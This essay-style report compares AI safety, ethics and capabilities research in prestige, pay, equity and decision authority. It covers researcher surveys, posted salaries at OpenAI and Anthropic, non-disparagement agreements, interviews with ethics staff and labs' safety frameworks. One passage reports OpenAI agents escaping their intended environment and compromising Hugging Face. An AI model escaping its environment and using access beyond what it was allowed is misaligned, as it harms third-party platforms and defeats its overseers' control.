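| Grace and colleagues | 1,329 | Should society prioritise safety research more or less than it does now? | 70% more |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Bias 4.5%, alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
| Field | 111 | Do you agree that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks"? | 78% agreed |
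| AAAI members | 475 | Which matters more, an acceptable balance of risks and benefits or the direct pursuit of AGI? | 77% chose the balance |

The 70% and the 3.4% are compatible. A researcher whose greatest worry is misinformation may still want more safety research, especially when the definition covers any work to reduce risk. The question behind the 3.4% allowed only one worry, so it can't measure how seriously people take the others, though O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure a corrective to the safety field's focus on speculative risks.

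They also criticise Grace's AI Impacts survey for asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction. In their view, this treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. The objection applies less to the survey's question about priorities, which asks for a judgement about research. They report a 7.6% response rate for their own survey, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3% of those invited, and may have been unusually interested in AI's social effects.

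Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and suggested that better explanations would help. These experts may also be unfamiliar with the concepts because they think little of the subject and haven't bothered to learn its vocabulary.

Opinion may have shifted since these surveys. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would. The questions are too different to measure a trend. A researcher can also want to slow AI down and still think that most safety research is poor.

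### Arguments over what counts as serious work

Scientists may describe their field differently depending on whom they want to distinguish it from. Gieryn found this in the lectures of the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who presented science as practical and evidence-based when comparing it with religion, but as theoretical and disinterested when comparing it with engineering. Disputes over AI safety and ethics involve similar boundary work.

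Critics have long called AI safety research speculative. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, replied that a better comparison was planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Part of the disagreement is about timing, since precautions seem premature only if the danger is far off.

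Recent events support Russell's side of the argument. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an escape is no longer hypothetical, though it doesn't settle whether AI could cause human extinction.

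Ethics researchers face the opposite complaint, that their problems are too ordinary. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe people who dismiss the field as "non-technical" or irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. One reply is that much of ethics research is plainly technical. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag applicants who are likely to default on a loan. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. The model catches 80% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group really would default:

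- In group A it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. That is 20% of the 50 reliable applicants.
- In group B it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly. That is 5% of the 80 reliable applicants.

The model is equally accurate for both groups by two reasonable standards, yet a reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. A better algorithm could reduce the errors, but as long as some remain and the groups' default rates differ, it can't equalise all three measures. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Many ethics scholars would therefore add that "technical" is the wrong test of seriousness, because that decision isn't a mathematical one.

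Some ethics scholars accuse safety researchers of serving the companies they claim to restrain. The dispute became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training frontier models. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics argued that the letter emphasised speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Talk of immensely powerful AI can also serve as advertising for the companies that build it.

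Safety researchers can reply that a warning may be true even if a company profits from it. Bristow and colleagues accept this, noting that companies can exploit such warnings whether or not they are true. Ethics research has a similar problem, since some FAccT participants worry about the conference's dependence on technology companies. Knowing who benefits from a claim is a good reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

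### Why safety's standing rose

A fixed ranking of AI work can't easily explain how safety became respectable. In May 2023 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had given similar warnings for years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too, and that 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed with the statement. Merton's theory fits this well, because an old argument got far more attention once eminent scientists endorsed it.

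But researchers' opinions had changed before Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, and before the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in summer 2022. By October 2023 it was 70%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The two men may have made safety famous and easier for colleagues to discuss openly, but they can't have caused the earlier rise.

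Safety research may have gained standing partly because the work itself changed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) recast worries about advanced AI as problems that machine-learning researchers could test. Interpretability, which became a large part of safety research, went further, since it can be done without users or political theory. Frontier labs have built teams to do it. This supports Abbott's theory, because safety research gained standing as it came to rely more on machine learning's own methods. The labs also have a practical reason for their interest, since understanding a model may help them improve it.

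Governments became a powerful new client for safety researchers. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and its testing of frontier models gave evaluators and red-teamers a national role. The theory that prestige follows powerful clients fits this case better than Abbott's theory, which would not predict much prestige for work that involves politics and human misuse.

By 2026 many people who had made their names in capabilities work were publicly calling for caution. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Concern about losing control no longer marks someone as an outsider. But signing a statement takes little effort, and a chief scientist can support one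 while still giving the most admired jobs to people who build models.

### Whether ethics gained as well

Ethics gained some recognition before safety did. It already had its own conferences by 2020, when NeurIPS required authors to discuss the broader effects of their research. That made ethics part of ordinary publishing, although authors could treat the requirement as paperwork.

Researchers don't rank ethics below safety when asked about their priorities. Grace and colleagues added work on bias to the examples of safety research shown to half of their 2023 respondents, and this did not change support for prioritising the field. One extra example may have been too small a change to affect the answers, but the result doesn't suggest that researchers consider bias a lesser problem. In the 2024 survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry.

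Government support was less even. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute remained a powerful client for safety researchers but was no longer a potential client for researchers who study discrimination.

Ethics work that resembles machine learning may also have gained more prestige than other ethics work. A fairness measure can go into a standard conference paper, but spending months helping welfare claimants shape a system produces results that are harder to compare. Only 0.1% of respondents in the 2024 survey named a lack of public participation as their greatest worry about AI, though involving affected people is one of the methods that most distinguish ethics research from safety research.

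## Pay and equity in safety, ethics and capabilities jobs

OpenAI advertises similar base salaries for safety and capabilities researchers, while Anthropic advertises much higher salaries for some capabilities jobs than for alignment jobs. Both companies usually offer policy staff less than researchers of either kind. These salaries exclude equity (shares in the company), which probably makes up most of what a lab researcher earns. Once equity is included, a safety researcher's pay probably depends more on the employer than on the choice between safety and capabilities work.

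### Posted salaries at OpenAI

California requires employers with at least 15 staff to include a pay range in job advertisements, so readers can compare pay on the labs' careers pages. OpenAI's advertisements are undated, but those in the table below were online between June and November 2026.

Three are for safety researchers at OpenAI. *Researcher, Alignment* covers experiments on whether models follow human intent; *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* covers safeguards against extreme threats; and *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* covers work to stop AI agents taking harmful actions. Axios reported the salary for a fourth safety job, on biological and chemical risks, in July.

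The OpenAI capabilities jobs range from designing new models (*Researcher, Training*) to automating the company's own research (*Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*). *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)* involves improving models before they go into ChatGPT. The policy job, OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, involves writing rules for how models answer questions about dangerous biology and chemistry.

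| Job at OpenAI | Kind of work | Base pay |
|---|---|---:|
| Alignment | Safety | $295,000–$500,000 |
| Frontier risk mitigations | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Biological and chemical risks | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Agent safety | Safety | $380,000–$500,000 |
| Model training | Capabilities | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Reinforcement learning and reasoning | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 |
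| Automated AI research | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Post-training for ChatGPT | Capabilities | $380,000–$500,000 |
| Biological and chemical policy | Policy | $207,000–$295,000 |

Several safety jobs have the same pay range as a capabilities job. The most useful comparison is between agent safety and post-training, because they require similar skills and OpenAI doesn't require safety experience for the agent safety job. If agent safety paid less, many people qualified for it could apply to the post-training team instead.

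The midpoint for model training is $450,000, about 13% above the midpoint for alignment. But the training advertisement lists GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, as recent models, so its pay range may be out of date. OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026), a newer advertisement for a capabilities job, gave a range of $445,000 to $555,000. So some capabilities specialists are offered more, though the jobs are only roughly matched in seniority. OpenAI asks for at least four years of research engineering for the frontier-risk job and doesn't specify a number of years for most of the others.

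The gap between research and policy is wider. The policy job is senior and deals with the same dangers as the biological and chemical research job, yet its salary range ends where the research job's begins. A likely reason is that many other companies are bidding for people who can train models. How seriously OpenAI takes biological weapons can't explain the difference. Policy salaries also vary a good deal. OpenAI's *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* (2026) lists $171,000 to $280,000, while OpenAI's *Product Policy Manager* lists $345,000.

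### Posted salaries at Anthropic

Anthropic's job advertisements are easier to date, so they show how quickly pay ranges change. In January 2026 the company was advertising *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and *Research Engineer, Pre-training*. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Anthropic later posted newer versions of both advertisements, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) and *Research Engineer, Pretraining*.

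Anthropic's nearest equivalent to ethics research is its work on societal impacts, which includes studying how people use Claude. It advertised two such jobs, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026) and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026). The table also includes two other Anthropic jobs. *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) involves teaching models to write software, and *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) involves managing access to models' hacking abilities.

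| Job at Anthropic | Kind of work | Date in 2026 | Base pay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Alignment science | Safety | January | $315,000–$340,000 |
| Pre-training | Capabilities | January | $340,000–$425,000 |
| Alignment science | Safety | March | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Pre-training | Capabilities | June | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for code | Capabilities | August | $500,000–$850,000 |
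| Societal impacts, scientist | Ethics | March | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Societal impacts, engineer or scientist | Ethics | March | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Cyber policy lead | Policy | August | $285,000–$330,000 |

The gap between the midpoints of the alignment and pre-training pay ranges grew from $55,000 in January to $175,000 by June, while Anthropic's range for alignment stayed at $350,000 to $500,000. The range for the coding job is $500,000 to $850,000, so it starts where the alignment range ends. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025) had the same range as the coding job when the company updated the listing in August.

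Part of this gap may come from seniority. Anthropic was hiring both junior and senior people for the societal impacts job with the $850,000 maximum, so a wide pay range may reflect more levels of seniority. That job also shows that the highest salaries aren't reserved for capabilities staff.

The alignment figure may be out of date too. On 21 August Anthropic edited both reinforcement-learning advertisements and its *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) within a minute, which suggests a bulk update that could have changed other salaries. In April 2024 Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* listed a range of $280,000 to $600,000, a higher maximum for alignment than in the first half of 2026. A revision does not necessarily reflect a change in how much the company values the work.

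### What posted ranges leave out

Both companies add equity and sometimes bonuses to base pay. In 2024 Anthropic called equity "a major component" of pay in eligible jobs. Neither company publishes grant sizes by team, so outsiders can't tell whether safety and capabilities researchers with equal salaries also receive equal equity.

Posted salaries leave out a large part of pay. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Anthropic's staff costs are more than $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year. That is well above its highest posted salary, even though the average includes recruiters and office managers. A few very large equity grants could raise both companies' averages.

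Suppose two OpenAI researchers each have a base salary of $400,000. One works on alignment and receives $2 million in shares over four years, while the other trains models and receives $6 million. Their advertised salaries are the same, but the alignment researcher's total pay is $900,000 a year and the other's is $1.9 million.

The date someone joined can matter as much as the job. If the share price triples, the alignment researcher's $2 million grant becomes worth $6 million. A capabilities researcher who joins after the rise with a $4 million grant will have less, despite the larger offer.

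### The same work at different employers

A safety researcher who leaves a lab usually gives up far more pay than one who stays but turns down a capabilities job. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts the pay of an AI postdoc, a researcher on a temporary university contract after a doctorate, at around $50,000. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000. Pay at American safety non-profits varies more, but $100,000 to $200,000 is a reasonable rough range for technical staff, and a few non-profits that compete with the labs for them pay more.

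| Employer | Job | Approximate base pay | Equity |
|---|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | $295,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| American safety non-profit | Technical researcher | $100,000–$200,000 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical researcher | $85,000–$190,000 | No |
| University | AI postdoc | $50,000 | No |

At the midpoints of the pay ranges, moving from alignment to model training within OpenAI adds about $50,000. Moving to OpenAI's alignment team adds about $250,000 for someone at a non-profit or the British institute, and nearly $350,000 for a postdoc. The postdoc comparison is relevant because OpenAI asks alignment applicants for a doctorate or equivalent experience. These figures don't account for San Francisco's high cost of living or British civil servants' generous pensions.

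At Anthropic, the midpoint of the base pay range is $250,000 higher for the coding job than for the alignment job. That is nearly as large as the $275,000 gap between Anthropic's alignment job and a typical non-profit one, so the kind of work can affect base pay almost as much as the employer does. With equity included, the employer probably matters more, because non-profits, universities and governments have no shares to give. That would change only if Anthropic gave its capabilities researchers much larger grants than its safety researchers.

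### The missing figures for ethics jobs

Anthropic's societal impacts jobs are an imperfect guide to pay in AI ethics because the salary is for a technical researcher who studies social questions. Anthropic asked for experience with machine-learning systems but made experience in societal impacts research optional, so a sociologist or lawyer might not qualify.

OpenAI has no comparable advertisement for a fairness researcher. It says that ethics work is embedded in many of its teams, which makes pay for that work harder to study. The law requires a pay range for each advertised job, so an engineer who tests for bias is covered by the range for engineers. There is also no good salary survey of the responsible AI staff at banks, hospitals and software companies, who may be the largest group in the field. The evidence can't show whether ethics staff as a whole earn less than safety staff.

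### Superstar pay

The highest offers in AI far exceed posted salary ranges. Epoch AI estimates that the best-paid researchers earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues at frontier labs. It attributes the gap to the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect". Small differences in ability can produce huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several less able people can't replace that person.

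Both conditions hold in AI. One researcher's improvement to a model can reach almost a billion ChatGPT users. Labs also have limited computing power for experiments, so judgement about which ones to run is valuable. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar would learn something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers wouldn't help much, because they would find the same two insights. If the third insight were worth $100 million, the lab could sensibly pay tens of millions extra for someone only one and a half times as productive.

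Competition raises pay further, since a lab will pay a lot for a small advantage if it expects the winner of a race to take most of the profit. Top researchers may also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run. Epoch AI accepts that nobody has a good measure of researcher quality, so it can't say how much of the pay gap the superstar effect explains.

Meta made the most famous offers, allegedly proposing $100 million packages to OpenAI researchers and offering one researcher $250 million over four years. The larger offer is $62.5 million a year, or 125 times the highest base salary for OpenAI's alignment job. The Berkman Klein Center's *How sky-high AI pay warps science* summarises an argument by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier that such pay discourages academic research and rests on a "myth of lone genius". They want institutions to compete on fairness and the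 integrity of their missions instead.

There is no public report of an offer on this scale for safety work. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its planning for severe risks, at $555,000 plus equity. That salary matched the maximum base salary for its data researcher job a few months later. The equity could have been worth far more than the salary, so the advertisement doesn't show how much senior safety staff earn in total. Some people known for safety research, including Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, have become extremely rich, but from their stakes as company founders.

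The superstar effect could apply to safety in principle. A better way to detect deception in models could protect as many users, and choosing the right experiment takes the same judgement. But the lab would capture less of the benefit, because a capabilities advance brings in customers, while preventing a disaster mostly benefits people outside the company, and prevented disasters are hard to count. Safety researchers also publish more of their methods, so rivals can often use their work without hiring them. The most likely exceptions are researchers whose safety work also improves the product, or who could easily move to a capabilities team.

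### Why people may accept less for safety work

Lower pay doesn't necessarily mean that an employer or its researchers think less of the work. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the extra pay people get for doing an unpleasant job, or the pay they give up to do a job they like. For example, a researcher willing to give up $80,000 a year to work on safety should choose a safety job that pays more than $370,000 over a capabilities job that pays $450,000.

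The market pay gap depends on how much the last person the employer needs to hire would give up to work on safety. Suppose capabilities jobs pay $450,000, 20 qualified people would each give up $80,000 to work on safety, and everyone else would give up nothing. A lab that needs ten safety researchers can hire them at $370,000. If it needs 30, it has to attract people with no preference for safety, so it must offer everyone $450,000 unless it pays its more committed researchers less. A growing safety team could therefore close the pay gap even if nobody's opinion of the work changed.

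Scientists do seem to accept lower pay for work they value. In a 2004 paper, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that companies that let them do and publish science offered about 25% less. Comparing offers made to the same person means that differences in ability distort the result much less than they would in a comparison between employees. The best test of whether AI researchers make the same trade would be a similar study of people with both safety and capabilities offers.

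The identical ranges at OpenAI suggest that any discount for safety work there is small, at least in base pay. The discount may be larger for people who choose a non-profit or government institute, although some of them never had an offer from a lab. Some researchers may also demand extra pay for capabilities work because they think it is dangerous, which would widen the pay gap even if no one thought less of safety work.

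One objection is that an employer can take advantage of people who care about safety. If a lab knows that a candidate would accept $370,000, it has little reason to offer $450,000. At $375,000 the candidate still prefers the safety job, but keeps only $5,000 of the job's $80,000 personal value, and the lab keeps the rest. Sanders and Schneier's proposal has the same weakness, because an employer that competes on its mission could use the mission to justify low pay.

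Modest pay excludes people with debts or relatives to support, however committed they are. Some people defend it as a way to select for commitment, since someone who joins a safety team for money may leave it for money. Competition between employers helps protect safety researchers from underpayment, because a researcher with only one possible safety employer has little bargaining power and may have to accept lower pay to do work they care about.

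### How equity can make criticism costly

Employees usually earn their shares gradually, a process known as vesting. Someone with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years has earned $1.5 million of it after 18 months. If they resign or are fired at that point, they lose the other $2.5 million. The vested shares may also be hard to sell, because employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company allows it.

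A delayed release can lower the value of any employee's equity, but this creates a particular conflict for safety staff, whose job may include arguing for a delay. If a delay lowered the company's value by 2%, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000 on paper. Banks have tried to limit a similar conflict in how they pay their risk officers.

OpenAI went further by putting vested shares at risk. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, or the chance to sell it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, believing that this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

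Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Within days the company promised not to cancel vested equity and released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

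The threat could have worked even if OpenAI never carried it out. Former employees risked losing several million dollars if they warned the public, and the secrecy kept outsiders from knowing who had stayed silent for that reason. Statements by former staff before May 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how satisfied they were with safety at the company.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it would stop, and that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to managers or the authorities. It gives less protection to employees who criticise a product in public.

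Share sales have weakened the companies' hold on employees. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and the company had earlier agreed to set the same sale limits for both groups. An employee who has sold a few million dollars of shares can more easily resign or speak out. But OpenAI still decides when sales happen, and unvested shares still give employees a financial reason to stay.

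Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would further reduce its leverage over employees, because they could sell vested shares without the company arranging a sale. They would probably have to wait several months, since companies usually bar staff from selling immediately after a listing. Until then, employees may feel unusually strong pressure to stay quiet, because a public warning about safety could lower the price of the shares they and their colleagues are waiting to sell.

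## Authority and promotion inside companies

Authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and neither high pay nor the respect of colleagues gives people that right. Suppose a lab has ten safety researchers who each earn $1 million a year and write widely admired papers, but who can only advise on launches. They find that a new model is unusually good at writing malware, and they recommend a delay. The vice-president in charge of the launch, who alone has the right to decide, reads their report and releases the model on schedule.

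In interview studies, AI ethics staff mostly describe themselves as advisers. Safety concerns have a more formal route at the frontier labs, which publish frameworks for deciding whether to approve models that might cause a catastrophe. Even there, executives or a review body make the final decision.

A person's influence depends on more than their formal rights. If a chief executive always follows the safety team's advice, the team affects releases as much as it would with a veto. A veto matters only when the two disagree, so disagreements are the best evidence of who has authority.

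### What ethics staff said in interviews

In 2020 Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf published a study of "ethics owners", their term for employees responsible for handling ethical problems at technology companies. In an earlier article with danah boyd, they described three Silicon Valley beliefs that work against such employees: faith in technical solutions, meritocracy and the market.

Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked for more practical obstacles. They approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at large companies. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly. Their difficulties came from how the companies organised work:

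- Launches took priority. Executives set release dates, and product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changes were hard to make.
- Ethics was difficult to measure. Companies judged teams on a few main figures, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern had to show that slowing a product down would save more money than it lost, and never saw evidence strong enough.
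- Frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

Ethics staff depend on personal relationships to get anything done, so a reorganisation probably hurts them more than it hurts a manager with formal power.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These staff had no authority over products, so they had to negotiate. They could win changes by arguing that a problem might violate a regulation or make the product worse. One of Ali's interviewees similarly offered to help teams make a better product, and rarely said "fairness" or "ethics".

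Arguing that ethics work improves the product helps someone who wants to fix speech-recognition software that fails on some accents, but not someone who thinks the company shouldn't build an accurate system for monitoring workers at all. Ahlawat and colleagues therefore describe an ethics limited to what fits compliance or product quality.

Both studies found decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal commitments and what it does day to day. For example, a company that promises to check every product for bias might not do the checks. Or staff might do every check but product managers ignore the findings, so the company follows its policy without achieving the policy's purpose. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was especially prone to this second kind of failure because its results are hard to measure. They cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made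 recommendations that nobody carried out, though the figure doesn't show what share of recommendations this happened to.

Newer research suggests that the problem persists. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng and Balayn reviewed 161 studies from six years and found that employer support was still uneven. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes fieldwork at one organisation in 2023. The researchers had planned to improve the organisation's responsible AI checklists and templates, but found that staff resistance to using them was the more pressing problem.

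Ali's interviewees often attributed power to product managers, who control a project's time and money. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) argues instead that product managers mostly uphold standards set by senior leaders and have little independent authority over ethics. Both accounts could be right, since a product manager may be able to refuse an ethics researcher's request but unable to move a launch date that executives have chosen.

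Much of this evidence comes from ethics staff describing their own frustrations, and their managers might describe the same events differently. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who worked outside ethics. He said he had never needed the fairness team, because small teams could not audit every product and each product team had its own standards. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The studies also provide little evidence about safety researchers at frontier labs, whose position may be stronger.

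### How a concern can fail before launch

Suppose a company is four weeks from launching an AI tool that summarises patients' medical notes, and a responsible AI researcher finds that it leaves out drug allergies in 2% of notes written in standard English and 6% of notes written in other dialects. Fixing this would take six weeks. The case is invented, but most of the obstacles below resemble ones that Ali's interviewees described.

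| Stage | Who can overrule the researcher | How |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the problem | The researcher's manager or the product team | Refuse the money or staff time to label more data |
| Agreeing that it matters | The engineers | Point out that no rule sets an acceptable gap |
| Scheduling the fix | The product manager | Put it off until after the launch |
| Appealing to senior management | A vice-president | Decline to obstruct another executive's product |
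| Reviewing the launch | The executive who signs off | Accept the risk and add a warning for users |

A researcher who raises a concern about a launch can delay it only by winning at all five stages of the decision. If the person in charge of each stage would back the researcher 80% of the time, independently of the others, the researcher would delay the launch only about a third of the time. A company can therefore usually ignore the problem even when all five people are fairly sympathetic. Giving a reviewer a veto reverses the default, because the launch then needs the reviewer's approval.

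The law can also change the result. If the missing allergies might violate a health regulation, the company's lawyers have their own reason to demand a delay, and the researcher no longer has to persuade everyone that fairness matters. The six-week fix also might not have threatened the launch date if the product team had consulted the researcher while designing the tool. Several of Ali's interviewees reported better experiences when teams involved them that early.

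### Why prevented harm rarely earns a promotion

Companies can easily reward work with a visible result. An engineer who changes a shopping assistant can show within weeks that customers who received the new version bought 1% more than those who didn't. The engineer can cite that figure in a case for promotion.

Suppose a safety engineer halves a product's annual risk of a serious accident, from 4% to 2%. If such an accident would cost $500 million, the work is worth $10 million a year on average. But even without the work, most years would pass with no accident. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a company would have to watch more than 1,000 similar products for a year with the safeguard and as many without it, and no promotion committee has that evidence. If an accident does happen, the committee may count it against the engineer who reduced the risk.

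Based on interviews, Ali and colleagues report that companies tend to judge staff on their contribution to the main business figures, so careful work that delays a launch can harm a career. The study did not examine promotion records, and there seem to be no public data comparing promotion rates for safety, ethics and capabilities staff. It is therefore unknown whether safety or ethics staff are promoted more slowly.

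Safety researchers at frontier labs may find it easier to show results than the ethics staff in these interviews did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a test of forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model. A researcher could use that improvement in a promotion case. Many safety researchers can also point to published papers. An ethics specialist who persuades a team to abandon a harmful feature has no score to show, and confidentiality may prevent them from describing the work outside the company.

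If a company rewards staff for better test scores, they may choose problems that are easy to measure or improve a score without reducing harm. The company could instead reward people for finding serious problems early, whether or not an accident would have followed. Managers would then have to judge how serious each problem was, and employees might exaggerate the problems they find.

Employers can change promotion criteria. In 2024, after serious security breaches, Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review. Security work, like safety work, succeeds when nothing happens, so the same approach could work for AI safety or ethics. One of Ali's interviewees had similarly been advised to get the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as one of the company's main goals.

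Authority and promotion also depend partly on whether safety staff work in a dedicated team or are embedded in product teams. A dedicated team usually has a manager who understands the work and can argue for its members' promotion, while an embedded safety engineer may report to the product manager whose launch the engineer wants to delay.

### The personal risk of raising concerns

When a company has no set procedure for stopping a launch, someone has to volunteer to object and risk being unpopular. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to discover a problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. He said ethics staff were often not senior enough to make such decisions, yet felt pressure to make them.

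Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. One woman of colour said people who had experienced discrimination themselves were often the most committed to the work, which may lead them to speak up more. She also said she felt she had to answer hostile responses diplomatically. A sample of 25 can't show how common this is, and it may leave out some of the worst cases, since many people refused to take part over confidentiality agreements or other worries.

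A formal reporting channel can reduce the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for catastrophic risks, lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and commits the company to protecting them from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on the reports, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the executive who runs the policy.

However, the channel is designed for breaches of the policy, and an employee may believe that executives followed every step correctly and still made a reckless decision. Anthropic gives such employees some means of objecting by sharing its full risk reports with at least 200 staff and seeking internal feedback before executives approve the reports. The board also receives that feedback, but only after the executives have decided.

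### Who can stop a release at the frontier labs

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks for advanced AI by December 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

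OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out the company's current division of powers. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs, but it has no veto, because OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

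Under Anthropic's policy, as revised in 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or release models, which formally amounts to a veto. But the policy's governance section has no rule for what happens if the two disagree, and the veto would be weak if the chief executive could replace the officer. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who already had considerable influence.

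The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors, normally learn of a decision after executives have made it. But they must approve a decision if the case for it relies heavily on the risks that other companies already pose. For example, Anthropic might argue for releasing a model that could help criminals because a rival's model already helps them just as much. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

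Google DeepMind has published the least about who decides. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the release of a model with dangerous capabilities only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but doesn't identify that body or its members. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the document, calls its governance section thin. Google (2026) adds that a Launch Review forum at DeepMind approves model releases. A council of senior Google managers and board members from its parent company, Alphabet, complements these reviews.

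| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board committee can delay a release |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve some decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Safety, legal and compliance reviewers | Launch Review forum | Not specified |

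The frameworks concentrate on extreme risks. DeepMind's covers weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, so the researcher worried about missing allergies could not use it to stop a launch. There are a few exceptions elsewhere, such as chipmaker NVIDIA's framework, which includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. But the leading labs have no equally detailed public rules for deciding when bias should stop a release.

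Executives can also change the rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with commitments that depend partly on what its competitors do. Changes to the policy need the board's approval, but the company only has to consult the trust.

### What is known about how labs use these powers

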